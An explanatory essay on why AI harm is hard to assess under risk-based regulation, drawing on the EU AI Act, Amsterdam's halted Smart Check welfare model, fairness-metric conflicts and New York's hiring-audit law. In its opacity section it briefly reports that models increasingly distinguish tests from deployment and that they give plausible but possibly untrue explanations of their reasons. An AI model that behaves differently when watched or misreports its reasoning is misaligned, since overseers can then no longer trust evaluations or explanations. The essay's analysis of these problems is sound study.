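# Why the risk an AI system poses to the people it affects is hard to assess

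## What it means to judge an AI system by the harm it may do

Outcome-based assessment means judging an AI system by the likelihood and severity of the harm it may cause, rather than by how its makers built it. It considers harm to affected parties, meaning the people, groups, organisations and environments the system affects, whether or not they use it. Laws and policy papers usually call this approach "risk-based". The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that applies across sectors, explicitly adopts it. *Recital 26*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, calls for rules that fit "the intensity and scope of the risks that AI systems can generate".

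Risk-based regulation is older than AI law. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, traces its popularity to Britain in the 1990s, when policy makers wanted to relieve industry of what they saw as over-regulation and to put scarce resources where they mattered most. Food and banking regulators also adopted it. In European meat inspection, the public is at risk, and inspectors measure that risk by the presence of bacteria such as salmonella. They examine an animal or carcass further if it shows signs of risk. Drawing on the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, Fry says a risk-based regulator must identify who or what is at risk, decide how much risk is tolerable, assess the risk, sort cases into categories, and tie those categories to its powers and resources. Data can inform all five tasks, but deciding who counts and how much harm is tolerable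 remains a value judgment.

### Why effects and not techniques

Judging AI systems by the harm they may do is appealing partly because it leaves harmless uses largely unregulated. *Risk levels*, a guide to the AI Act from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, puts the vast majority of AI applications in this group, including spam filters, product suggestions, customer service chatbots and computer games, and notes that they face few rules or none. A law that imposed the same duties on everything called "AI" would burden all these applications.

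Such a law would also miss some dangerous systems. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) checked existing definitions of AI against the requirements for a legal definition. Definitions based on the ability to achieve goals in the world are over-inclusive, because they cover game-playing programs, which need no regulation. They are also under-inclusive, because they leave out dangerous systems such as a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians and so does not achieve its goals. Schuett proposes that lawmakers start from the specific risks they want to reduce and then name the main causes of those risks, which may be techniques, applications or capabilities.

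Rules about effects should also keep working as technology changes. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) makes a comparison with crop breeding. A rule limited to genetic modification would not cover crops altered by provoking random mutations, which may be just as risky for food safety and the environment, or riskier. *Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2022) goes furthest, arguing that a future-proof rule should be based on outcomes for people, society and the environment, whether or not anyone classes the system as AI.

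Few advocates of this principle, though, would rely on it alone. *Relational Artificial Intelligence* also recommends rules on the inputs and processes of development, and *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* allows technical criteria in narrow circumstances. The disagreement is mostly about how far regulation can rely on an estimate of harm by itself, which depends on how the estimate is made.

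### Risk as a sum

The usual definition of risk comes from safety engineering. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for safety standards, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. *Article 3* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, defines it in nearly the same way, as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm.

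Another widely used definition comes from ISO 31000, a general standard for managing organisations. It defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. The difference matters to affected parties because a bank assessing risks to its own objectives would count a fine or a lost customer, but would count an applicant's loss only if it also affected the bank. Under the safety definition, the applicant's loss counts whether or not the bank is affected.

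Neither the Act nor the guide's definition, as reported, fixes a formula for the "combination". The common reading, which Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, call the dominant technical one, is an expected value. The assessor multiplies the probability of each possible harm by its severity and adds up the results:

R = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

Here R is the risk, p₁ is the probability of the first harm on the list, s₁ is its severity, and so on through all n harms. If a harm can happen many times in a year, p is the expected number of occurrences. Zanotti and colleagues use volcanoes as an example. A huge eruption may carry less risk than a moderate one if the moderate one is far more likely.

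### A loan-screening tool

Take an invented case. A bank uses an AI tool to screen 50,000 loan applicants a year. The tool wrongly refuses 2% of them, which is 1,000 people, and each loses 800 euros on average, say by borrowing elsewhere at a higher rate. With one kind of harm on the list the sum is short:

R = 50,000 × 0.02 × €800 = €800,000 a year

Now suppose that 5,000 of the applicants belong to a minority and that the tool makes more mistakes about them.

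| Group | Applicants | Wrongly refused | Error rate | Total loss | Average loss per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 5,000 | 300 | 6% | €240,000 | €48 |
| Everyone else | 45,000 | 700 | about 1.6% | €560,000 | about €12 |
| All | 50,000 | 1,000 | 2% | €800,000 | €16 |

The minority makes up a tenth of the applicants but suffers three tenths of the wrong refusals. A different tool with a 2% error rate in both groups would wrongly refuse 100 minority applicants and 900 others, and its total would also be 800,000 euros. An assessor who looked only at the total could not tell the two tools apart.

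Zanotti and colleagues recommend breaking risk into components, as disaster planners do. The hazard is the source of possible harm, here a wrong refusal. Exposure is who or what the hazard could reach, and vulnerability is how badly it hurts those it does reach. Using the flat figure of 800 euros means treating everyone as equally vulnerable. If minority applicants had fewer other lenders to turn to and lost 1,600 euros each, the total would rise to 1.04 million euros, and a tenth of the applicants would bear nearly half of it. Exposure can matter even more. If the same tool screened five million people with the same error rate, it would do 80 million euros of harm a year, so a minor hazard can amount to a high risk when many people are exposed to it.

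To calculate the split, the bank has to know who belongs to the minority, but EU law tightly restricts the processing of data on matters such as ethnic origin. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems process such data, exceptionally and under safeguards, to find and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, extends that permission to the organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. Its preamble warns that biased scoring tools for public permits and licences can shut groups out of public services.

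Even with the data, someone has to choose which groups to compare and how large a gap to accept. Fry objects to the risk-based model partly for this reason, arguing that the way people define risks tends to reproduce prevailing views about whose interests matter. Splitting the total by group partly answers that objection, but only for groups the assessor thought to look at.

### What the sum takes for granted

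The loan calculation came out easily because the example supplied five things that real assessments have to establish:

- The assessor knows the uses. This tool screens loan applications and does nothing else.
- The assessor knows the affected parties. Applicants are the obvious ones, but the circle can be wide. For self-driving cars, a standard that Ziosi and colleagues cite lists pedestrians, taxicab unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates along with the passengers.
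- The assessor can list the hazards. The sum above has only one. It leaves out wrong approvals, which saddle people with debts they cannot repay, so a tool that approved everyone would score a perfect zero.
- The assessor can measure the error rates. Somebody has to be able to tell a wrong refusal from a right one, often enough to trust the 2%.
- The tool has an owner who can correct it. An estimate of harm protects nobody if no one can act on it.

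Critics of risk-based rules mostly attack one or more of these. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that such rules rest on the assumptions that regulators can list risks in advance, that causes lead to effects in stable ways, and that the regulator's own intervention leaves the system's behaviour basically unchanged. The last assumption can fail even for the loan tool. Once applicants learn what it rewards, they will write their applications differently, and last year's error rate may no longer hold. Fry goes further, arguing that certain AI technologies present deep uncertainty, in which nobody can calculate either the probability or the impact of a bad outcome, the p and s in the formula.

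The owner of a risk needs both knowledge of it and control over it. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, write that regulation makes firms responsible on the assumption that they can predict and control the risks of their activity. They cite the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who hold that accountability requires the same party to have knowledge and control at the same time. AI supply chains tend to separate the two. A developer trains the model, a deployer builds it into a service, and a user, such as the bank, uses the service. The bank sees the refusals but may be unable to retrain the model, while the developer could retrain it but never meets an applicant. Reed and colleagues conclude that rules which rely on the bank's foresight may become increasingly unworkable, but not that regulators must excuse the bank.

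### The five steps of an assessment

Risk management standards differ in detail, but Ziosi and colleagues find that most share the same core stages. For the loan tool, the stages would run roughly as follows.

1. **Scope.** The assessor sets down what the tool is for, where it operates, who may be affected and what level of risk would be acceptable. The risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks for much of this, including why the organisation is developing the system and who the stakeholders are.
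2. **Identification.** The assessor looks for sources of harm and the events that could follow from them: wrong refusals, wrong approvals, a leak of applicants' data.
3. **Analysis.** Tests, records and outside information give each harm a likelihood and a severity. This is where the 2% and the 800 euros come from.
4. **Evaluation.** The assessor compares the result with the level of risk accepted at the start, and the organisation decides whether to go ahead.
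5. **Mitigation.** The organisation reduces the risk until it is acceptable, for instance by retraining the tool or by sending borderline refusals to a loan officer.

Monitoring and consultation continue throughout all five steps. The steps don't always happen in order, because a hazard found late can force the assessor to redraw the scope. An early mistake also affects later steps. If the scope omits a group of people, no later test will measure what happens to them.

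### Where the law requires it

The AI Act makes these steps a legal duty for the systems it classes as high-risk. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the high-risk uses, so the loan tool would probably qualify. Under *Article 9*, in the European Commission's edition, the provider (the Act's word for the developer) must run a risk management process for as long as the system is in service. Reed and colleagues point out that the Act's "deployer" is what others would call the user. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and estimate them both for the system's intended purpose, which the provider specifies, and for foreseeable misuse. It must add any risks that emerge after release. It must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set beforehand. The risk that remains after mitigation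 must be "acceptable", but the article gives no figure for an acceptable level.

The Act also limits the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. The risks that the provider must identify do not include harm to the environment, although the Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes serious damage to property or the environment.

The high-risk duties are not yet binding. They were due to start applying on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law, such as medical devices. Other parts of the Act already apply. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* dates the first prohibitions to February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models to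 August 2025.

The European Union attributes the delay to late technical standards and the late creation of national authorities. The European Commission had reported that CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, could not deliver the standards by August 2025. It had also explained that standards help companies understand what to do and authorities know what to check. Lawmakers had agreed on the principle well before anyone had finished writing down how to apply it.

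### Generality, autonomy and opacity

The loan tool is narrow, but many AI systems are general-purpose, meaning they can do many tasks, including tasks their developers did not plan for. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review by more than 100 experts, defines general-purpose AI similarly and adds that people frequently adapt it to particular fields. This generality makes it harder to assume that the assessor knows how a system will be used and, therefore, whom it will affect. New uses can also spread faster than assessors can evaluate them. According to the report's first edition (2025), cheating on schoolwork with general-purpose AI went from negligible to widespread within a year.

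Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out actions without human approval of each one. A tool that sends out loan refusals itself has more autonomy than one that ranks applications for a loan officer. Reed and colleagues use the term "full autonomy" for an AI that can both make decisions and carry them out without approval. AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps, have what they call "solution autonomy", meaning that the user sets the goal and the system works out the means, which may include recruiting other AI systems or making payments. The assessor may then be unable to list all the hazards, because the harmful act may be one that nobody specified. It is also harder for the owner to step in, since a payment may have gone through before anyone looks.

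A model is opaque when assessors cannot learn why it behaves as it does or how it will behave in new conditions. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) distinguishes opacity to developers and deployers from opacity to affected people and oversight bodies. A bank may understand its scoring formula and keep it secret. A refused applicant then cannot detect or contest a mistake, but disclosure would solve the problem. Disclosure helps much less when the developer does not understand the model either. Reed and colleagues note that a language model asked for its reasons will produce a plausible explanation that need not be true.

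This deeper opacity makes the measured error rate less reliable. The rate is evidence about harm in use only if the model behaves the same way in use as in testing, and Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment. Opacity of this kind also makes errors harder to correct, because an owner who cannot find the cause has to guess at a remedy and then test again.

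## What happens when a narrow system is assessed with care

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. It is a useful comparison because it met most of the conditions that the loan example assumed. The model had a single intended purpose, the city knew it would mainly affect welfare applicants, and an official made the final decision on every application. The city both developed and used the model, so it could change the model if it saw harm. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined the project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave the journalists its code and ran their tests on applicant data that privacy law stopped it from sharing.

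### Smart Check

Amsterdam's caseworkers check each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The main hazard was therefore a wrongful investigation, which can distress applicants and delay money they need.

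Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworkers' first screening. It scored applications on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and flagged any that scored above 0.56. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and to find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

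Amsterdam had reason to be careful. The Dutch national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits, and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 of them of fraud. The scandal led the government to resign in 2021. Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model whose predictions people can trace to particular characteristics. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to leave out stand-ins for them such as postal codes. It consulted academics, its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte.

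The city's public description of the model, the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, lists impact assessments on data protection, AI and human rights. Under the procedure it describes, one enforcement employee would check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second would investigate, and an employee of another department would make the decision. Staff were trained not to trust the model too much.

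The city also consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. The members persuaded the city to use fewer variables, but they never accepted the project. In March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it.

Two months later the city tested the model on recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants, and found that it was biased against men and against people with a migration background. The city then reweighted its training data, which came from 3,400 past investigations. Among people whom investigators had judged worth investigating, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western nationality. Among people whom investigators had cleared, it did the reverse. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared, and in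 internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023 the city ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications. A flag could now lead to a real investigation. The model flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and it was no better at finding the applications that warranted one. The bias also came back, in the opposite direction.

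| Who screened | Whom they wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model, test without consequences | Men (14% more often than women), non-Dutch nationals (30% more often than Dutch nationals), people with a non-Western nationality (almost twice as often as those with a Western one) |
| Reweighted model, test without consequences | Men still; almost no gap by nationality |
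| Reweighted model, live pilot | Women (22% more often than men) and Dutch nationals |

Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city set the flagging threshold too low. Investigators had labelled more than half of the cases in the training data "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only around 7% of beneficiaries. A higher threshold could have fixed the excess flags, but the journalists found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

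Chance may have played a part. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that in the long run the model would wrongly flag 10% of each sex. In nearly one pilot in five, it would still wrongly flag one sex at least 22% more often than the other. A modest bias is therefore hard to distinguish from chance in a pilot of this size, and bias in smaller groups is even harder to detect. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned that a model could treat migrants fairly overall and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postal codes. Five yes-or-no characteristics would divide the pilot's applicants into 32 groups averaging 50 people each.

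Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. Paul de Koning, who managed it, said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. The team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, but Groot Wassink later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot with so much bias. The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

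### Two readings of the halt

Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* concludes that Amsterdam followed every piece of advice in the "Responsible AI playbook" and that the system still failed. De Zwart thinks the principles themselves were at fault. He says the city had a bias test and a human rights assessment but still continued with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". It is a bad idea, in his view, because nobody can predict a citizen's behaviour from data about the past.

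The assessment was at best a partial success. The city tested in stages, found harm and stopped before it could spread to many more people, but the tests before the pilot had cleared the model. In its Algorithm Register entry, the city told the public that the model treated people more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it judged applications better than staff did. The pilot contradicted the claim about accuracy and cast serious doubt on the one about equal treatment. The pilot's small scale protected applicants, as did an official who was willing to cancel the project after years of work.

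The halt also sent applicants back to caseworkers whose bias the city had measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that this was a decision too, and Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents. An outcome-based assessment would have to compare the model with the caseworkers. Accounts differ on whether the pilot allowed that comparison. The Pulitzer Center story describes a person reviewing the same applications as the model, whereas Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old screening, which left the city with nothing to compare it to. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

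### Why measures of fairness conflict

Researchers have proposed dozens of mathematical definitions of fairness, and Amsterdam aimed to satisfy one of them. Lighthouse Reports calculated four fairness measures for the first model.

| Measure | What it asks | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group does the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | What share of the whole group does it wrongly flag? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
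| False positive rate | Of the people who do not warrant investigation, what share does it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Of the people it flags, what share does not warrant investigation? | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures showed a bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the fourth, the false discovery rate, showed a bias against Dutch applicants, because flags against them were more often wrong. The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. Someone who thinks a flag should be equally likely to be correct for everybody would choose the false discovery rate and conclude that the model was biased against Dutch applicants. Reweighting narrowed the gap in false positives but widened the gap in false discoveries. It also widened a gap the city had not looked at, between full-time parents and people without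 children.

An identity due to the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explains why these measures pull against each other:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

Each term describes one group of people:

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who are true cases. Here a true case is someone whose application really warrants investigation.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who are true cases. It equals one minus the false discovery rate.
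- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of true cases that the model misses.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who are not true cases but whom the model flags anyway.

The identity follows from counting. A group of N people contains pN true cases, and the model correctly flags pN × (1−FNR) of them. There are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one, so multiplying the number of correct flags by this ratio gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the (1−p)N people who are not true cases gives the false positive rate.

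A model's flags can be equally reliable in two groups, and it can miss the same share of true cases in each, while innocent people in one group are more likely to be flagged. For example, a model might have a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.6 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people each. In the first group, 20% are true cases. The model catches 120 of the 200 and wrongly flags 80 of the other 800, a false positive rate of 10%. In the second group, 10% are true cases. The model catches 60 of the 100 and wrongly flags 40 of the other 900, a false positive rate of 4.4%. A person who has done nothing wrong is therefore more than twice as likely to face an investigation in the first group as in the second.

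If the developer brought the first group's rate down to 4.4% while still catching 120 true cases, the model could make only about 36 wrong flags in that group. A flag would then be right 77% of the time there and 60% of the time in the second group, so the groups would be unequal on a different measure. The identity allows all the measures to be equal only in special cases, such as when the base rates are the same or the model never flags anyone wrongly. A more accurate model could still narrow several gaps together, so the identity does not support Lighthouse Reports' stronger claim that less bias on one definition always means more on another.

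The identity also treats p as known. The figures for Amsterdam's first model imply base rates of about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones. Both rest on the judgment of the city's investigators, and the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. If investigators were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, some of the difference reflects their bias, and these figures don't show how much.

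### Whether harms to rights fit into one sum

Even after choosing a measure of fairness, an assessor has to weigh wrongful investigations against the good the model might do. The expected-value formula would put both in euros. Suppose a screening tool saves €2.4 million a year, as Amsterdam projected for Smart Check, but causes 1,000 extra wrongful investigations. By this formula, the tool does more good than harm only if the harm of each wrongful investigation is valued at less than €2,400, and no market or public record provides that value.

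Many people would object to weighing the taxpayers' savings against the wrong of singling out an applicant because of her origin. On this view, each person has a right to equal treatment, and the savings do not make up for violating it. The wrong also does not depend much on what she loses. An investigation that ends in a day and costs her nothing may still be discriminatory, so it could be a severe violation of her rights even if the financial harm is close to zero.

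*Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* contrasts the risk-based approach with a rights-based one, in which the rules apply whatever the level of risk. It also points out that, before any risks can be weighed, people disagree about what rights such as dignity or non-discrimination mean in practice, and therefore about what an assessor should measure. Judges usually interpret these rights case by case, after the event, and their rulings are hard to turn into general standards that a developer can test against in advance. Someone still has to choose an interpretation, and the paper warns that such choices may lack democratic legitimacy. It notes that under the AI Act as first proposed, most providers of high-risk systems would have assessed themselves.

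A defender of weighing can reply that the law already allows limits on most rights if they are proportionate to a legitimate aim. Both sides in Amsterdam appealed to proportionality. The city called Smart Check proportionate because it expected the model to cause fewer unnecessary investigations than caseworkers did under the existing process. The Participation Council questioned whether the city should score every applicant at all, calling this "disproportionate" because only around 3% of applications are fraudulent.

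A human-rights impact assessment can record this disagreement but cannot settle it. Amsterdam completed one, and according to its register entry, the city's risk analyses showed how far it could reduce the risks and which would remain. The Participation Council could advise against the pilot but could not stop it, and the elected city council did not hear about the project until the month the pilot was due to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, said that what counts as bias is a question of politics or ethics, "something you cannot put into a checkbox".

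One compromise is to treat rights as limits and add up only the harms that remain within those limits. A city could rule out any model that wrongly flags one group at more than, say, 1.25 times the rate of another, then choose the least harmful of the rest. This avoids weighing discrimination against other harms, but someone still has to choose the limit.

### New York's hiring audits

US employment regulators have long used a limit of this kind, the four-fifths rule, as a rule of thumb. They generally take it as evidence of adverse impact if a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. An employer that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women has an impact ratio of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for women and just meets the rule. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, uses the same ratio. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must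 commission an independent audit every year, publish the impact ratios by sex and ethnicity, and tell applicants about the tool, but the law does not require any particular audit result.

In practice, employers decide for themselves whether the law applies. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that the law could apply to one employer and not to another using the same model, depending on how much influence each gives the score.

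For that study, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. Nobody outside the companies can tell how many of the rest broke the law, because an employer with no audit on its website may use no such tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may have an audit it hasn't published. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

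The published results were suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. A low ratio could help someone sue the employer for discrimination, so the employer has a reason not to publish it. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) assembled a larger collection of 116 audits, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. Some audits had little connection with real hiring. The rules allow made-up test data where real data are too scarce, and in some cases the applicants' scores came from a random number generator.

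A more common problem, found in 83% of the audits, was that the sex or ethnicity of some applicants was missing. Suppose that in the example above another 50 people had applied without stating their sex. If all 50 were women and the employer rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150, or 27%, and their impact ratio would drop from 0.8 to 0.53. Using this worst-case method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could check might actually be below 0.8. They concede that the applicants with missing information are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

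Even with complete data, assessors would still have to decide what counts as harm. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on hiring tools and found that 20 of 21 common fairness metrics measure how severe unfairness is but not how likely it is. They then re-analysed an experiment in which a language model ranked the résumés of equally qualified white and Black men. With the four-fifths rule as the limit, 55% of the screenings counted as discriminatory. With a limit of two thirds, which they derived from a test of statistical significance, 21% of the same screenings did.

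In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced Local Law 144. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The city relied on complaints from the public, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the department. The department had found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The department agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It has since gained funding and staff under a new commissioner, and in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale tells businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general.

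### Problems that narrow systems already have

Both cities were assessing systems that had known uses and did not act on their own, and Amsterdam had chosen its model so that people could see how it reached a score. Smart Check had problems because the city had to use its own past decisions to learn what a suspicious application looked like, and because people disagreed about fairness in ways that more testing could not resolve. In New York, companies could decide whether to be assessed, and some had good reason to avoid it.

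New York is the less clear example, because opacity did play some part. Most employers lease their hiring tools from vendors, and neither they nor their auditors can usually inspect the model or its training data. A law could require vendors to give access, but the disagreements over labels, fairness measures and baselines would remain. An assessor of a general-purpose system may have to settle them again for each new use.

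## General-purpose systems and the choice of what to assess

Under product-safety law, what an assessor must examine depends on what the product is for. A ladder maker has to consider people who climb to the top rung, but not uses that no one could reasonably expect. The AI Act adopted this method. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's edition, defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside that purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.

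The loan tool's intended purpose is to screen a bank's loan applicants. A foreseeable misuse might be a branch manager using the same score to set interest rates. Before release, the provider has no duty to assess a use that is neither intended nor foreseeable.

Much of the assessment depends on these definitions. *Article 9*, in the European Commission's edition, requires providers to choose test metrics and thresholds that suit the system's intended purpose. The Act also defines "performance" as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, so this definition gives assessors nothing specific to test when a system has no particular purpose.

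The drafters of the EU's AI Act had narrow systems in mind. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, argue that the Act was based on a view of AI as statistical software whose harms came mostly from its data, and that regulating by intended purpose suited such software. The European Commission set out its approach in February 2020 and proposed the Act in April 2021. In June 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with no intended purpose. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose systems late in the process, which Boine and Rolnick compare to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

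### When the purpose could be almost anything

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a general-purpose system by everything its provider says about it. If the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, such as hiring, those uses count as part of its intended purpose and the system counts as high-risk. Forbidding such uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's marketing promotes them. The guidelines are not binding, and Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the final version is due by the end of 2026.

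This prevents providers from avoiding duties by declaring a harmless purpose on paper. Ziosi and colleagues warn that firms may try to game classification schemes in this way. But the guidelines' general principles establish only which duties apply, not how anyone could carry them out. A provider whose intended purpose includes every foreseeable high-risk use would have to assess the screening of job applicants, the scoring of borrowers and the marking of exams, each with its own metrics and affected parties.

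The provider can instead clearly exclude high-risk uses in all its materials. A company that then uses the system for one of them may take on the provider's obligations. CEE Legal Matters, a legal magazine, gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with its Copilot assistant, but an employee somewhere uses it to screen CVs anyway. The employer might become the provider of a high-risk system without realising it, which a lawyer quoted in the article thinks could be a "massive time bomb". The employer would then also have a duty to assess the system without knowing it.

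### The risk sum for an assistant

The loan tool's risk was easy to calculate because it had one use, 50,000 applicants, one error rate and one average loss. A general-purpose assistant needs a set of these figures for every use:

R = N₁e₁s₁ + N₂e₂s₂ + …

N₁ is the number of people the first use affects, e₁ is the share of them whom an error harms, and s₁ is the average severity of that harm. The next three terms describe the second use, and so on. Nobody knows how many uses there are, and the total omits the harm from any use that isn't listed, however severe that harm is.

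The number of people affected is hard to find even when the use is known. A developer can count accounts and conversations, but if a recruiter pastes 200 CVs into one conversation, the developer's records will show only one user.

Measuring an error rate requires a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is easier for a narrow model. The paper is another version of the one that made the comparison with crop breeding, and it uses "generative" for models trained without a specific task in mind. The developer of a narrow model holds back some data with known outcomes and checks the model's predictions against them. A language model learns by filling in missing words, and its score on that exercise is a poor guide to how well it summarises a contract. Evaluators therefore test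 broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions that don't resemble what people do with the model. Results also depend on how a company instructs or adapts the model, so two companies that use the same model for the same job can get different error rates.

Severity varies even more. An invented detail does no harm in a bedtime story, but in a legal filing it could cause someone to lose their case.

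Averages across all uses are of little help. Suppose an assistant carries out a million tasks a year and makes errors in 2% of them. These figures are invented:

| Use | Tasks | Errors at 2% | Loss per error | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting emails | 990,000 | 19,800 | €0.10 | €1,980 |
| Screening job applicants | 10,000 | 200 | €2,000 | €400,000 |

Screening makes up 1% of the tasks and causes more than 99% of the loss. If its true share were 2%, the total loss would roughly double, so a small error in estimating what people use the assistant for produces a large error in estimating harm.

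The 2% error rate can mislead in the same way. If the assistant actually made errors in 10% of screenings, the loss from screening would be €2 million, but the overall error rate would rise only to 2.08%. A test of 1,000 tasks, sampled in proportion to use, would include about ten screenings, and the assistant would get all ten right in about a third of such tests.

### What people use assistants for

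Public evidence about use is patchy. In January 2024 Brookings, a US research institute, published *Effective AI regulation requires understanding general-purpose AI*, a commentary that cites a collection of 570,000 real conversations with ChatGPT and research showing that people used GPT models for tasks that language benchmarks had not covered. A US government inventory listed more than 700 uses of all kinds of AI in federal agencies. These figures are nearly three years old, so they show the variety of uses better than they show what people mostly do with assistants now.

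The commentary's hiring examples show how much uses can vary within one field. An employer can ask an assistant to rate applications or summarise interviewers' notes. Applicants can use it to draft cover letters, and their former managers can use it to write references. When the employer uses it to rate applications, an assessor can at least look for wrong rejections. When applicants use it, this may disadvantage others who wrote their own letters, and a flattering reference may mislead the employer.

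None of these uses requires programming, so people can start a new one without telling the developer. Cheating on schoolwork became widespread within a year, probably in this way.

Governments can require organisations to report what they use AI for, as US federal agencies must, but these reports miss use by private individuals. Surveys reach individuals but are likely to miss malicious or embarrassing uses. Developers' logs give the broadest picture of use. Brookings urged developers to share findings from these logs, but acknowledged that the logs are hard to sort, commercially valuable and full of private information.

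Even complete logs would leave gaps in the risk calculation, because they show the recruiter's request and the assistant's ranking but not whether the recruiter followed the ranking.

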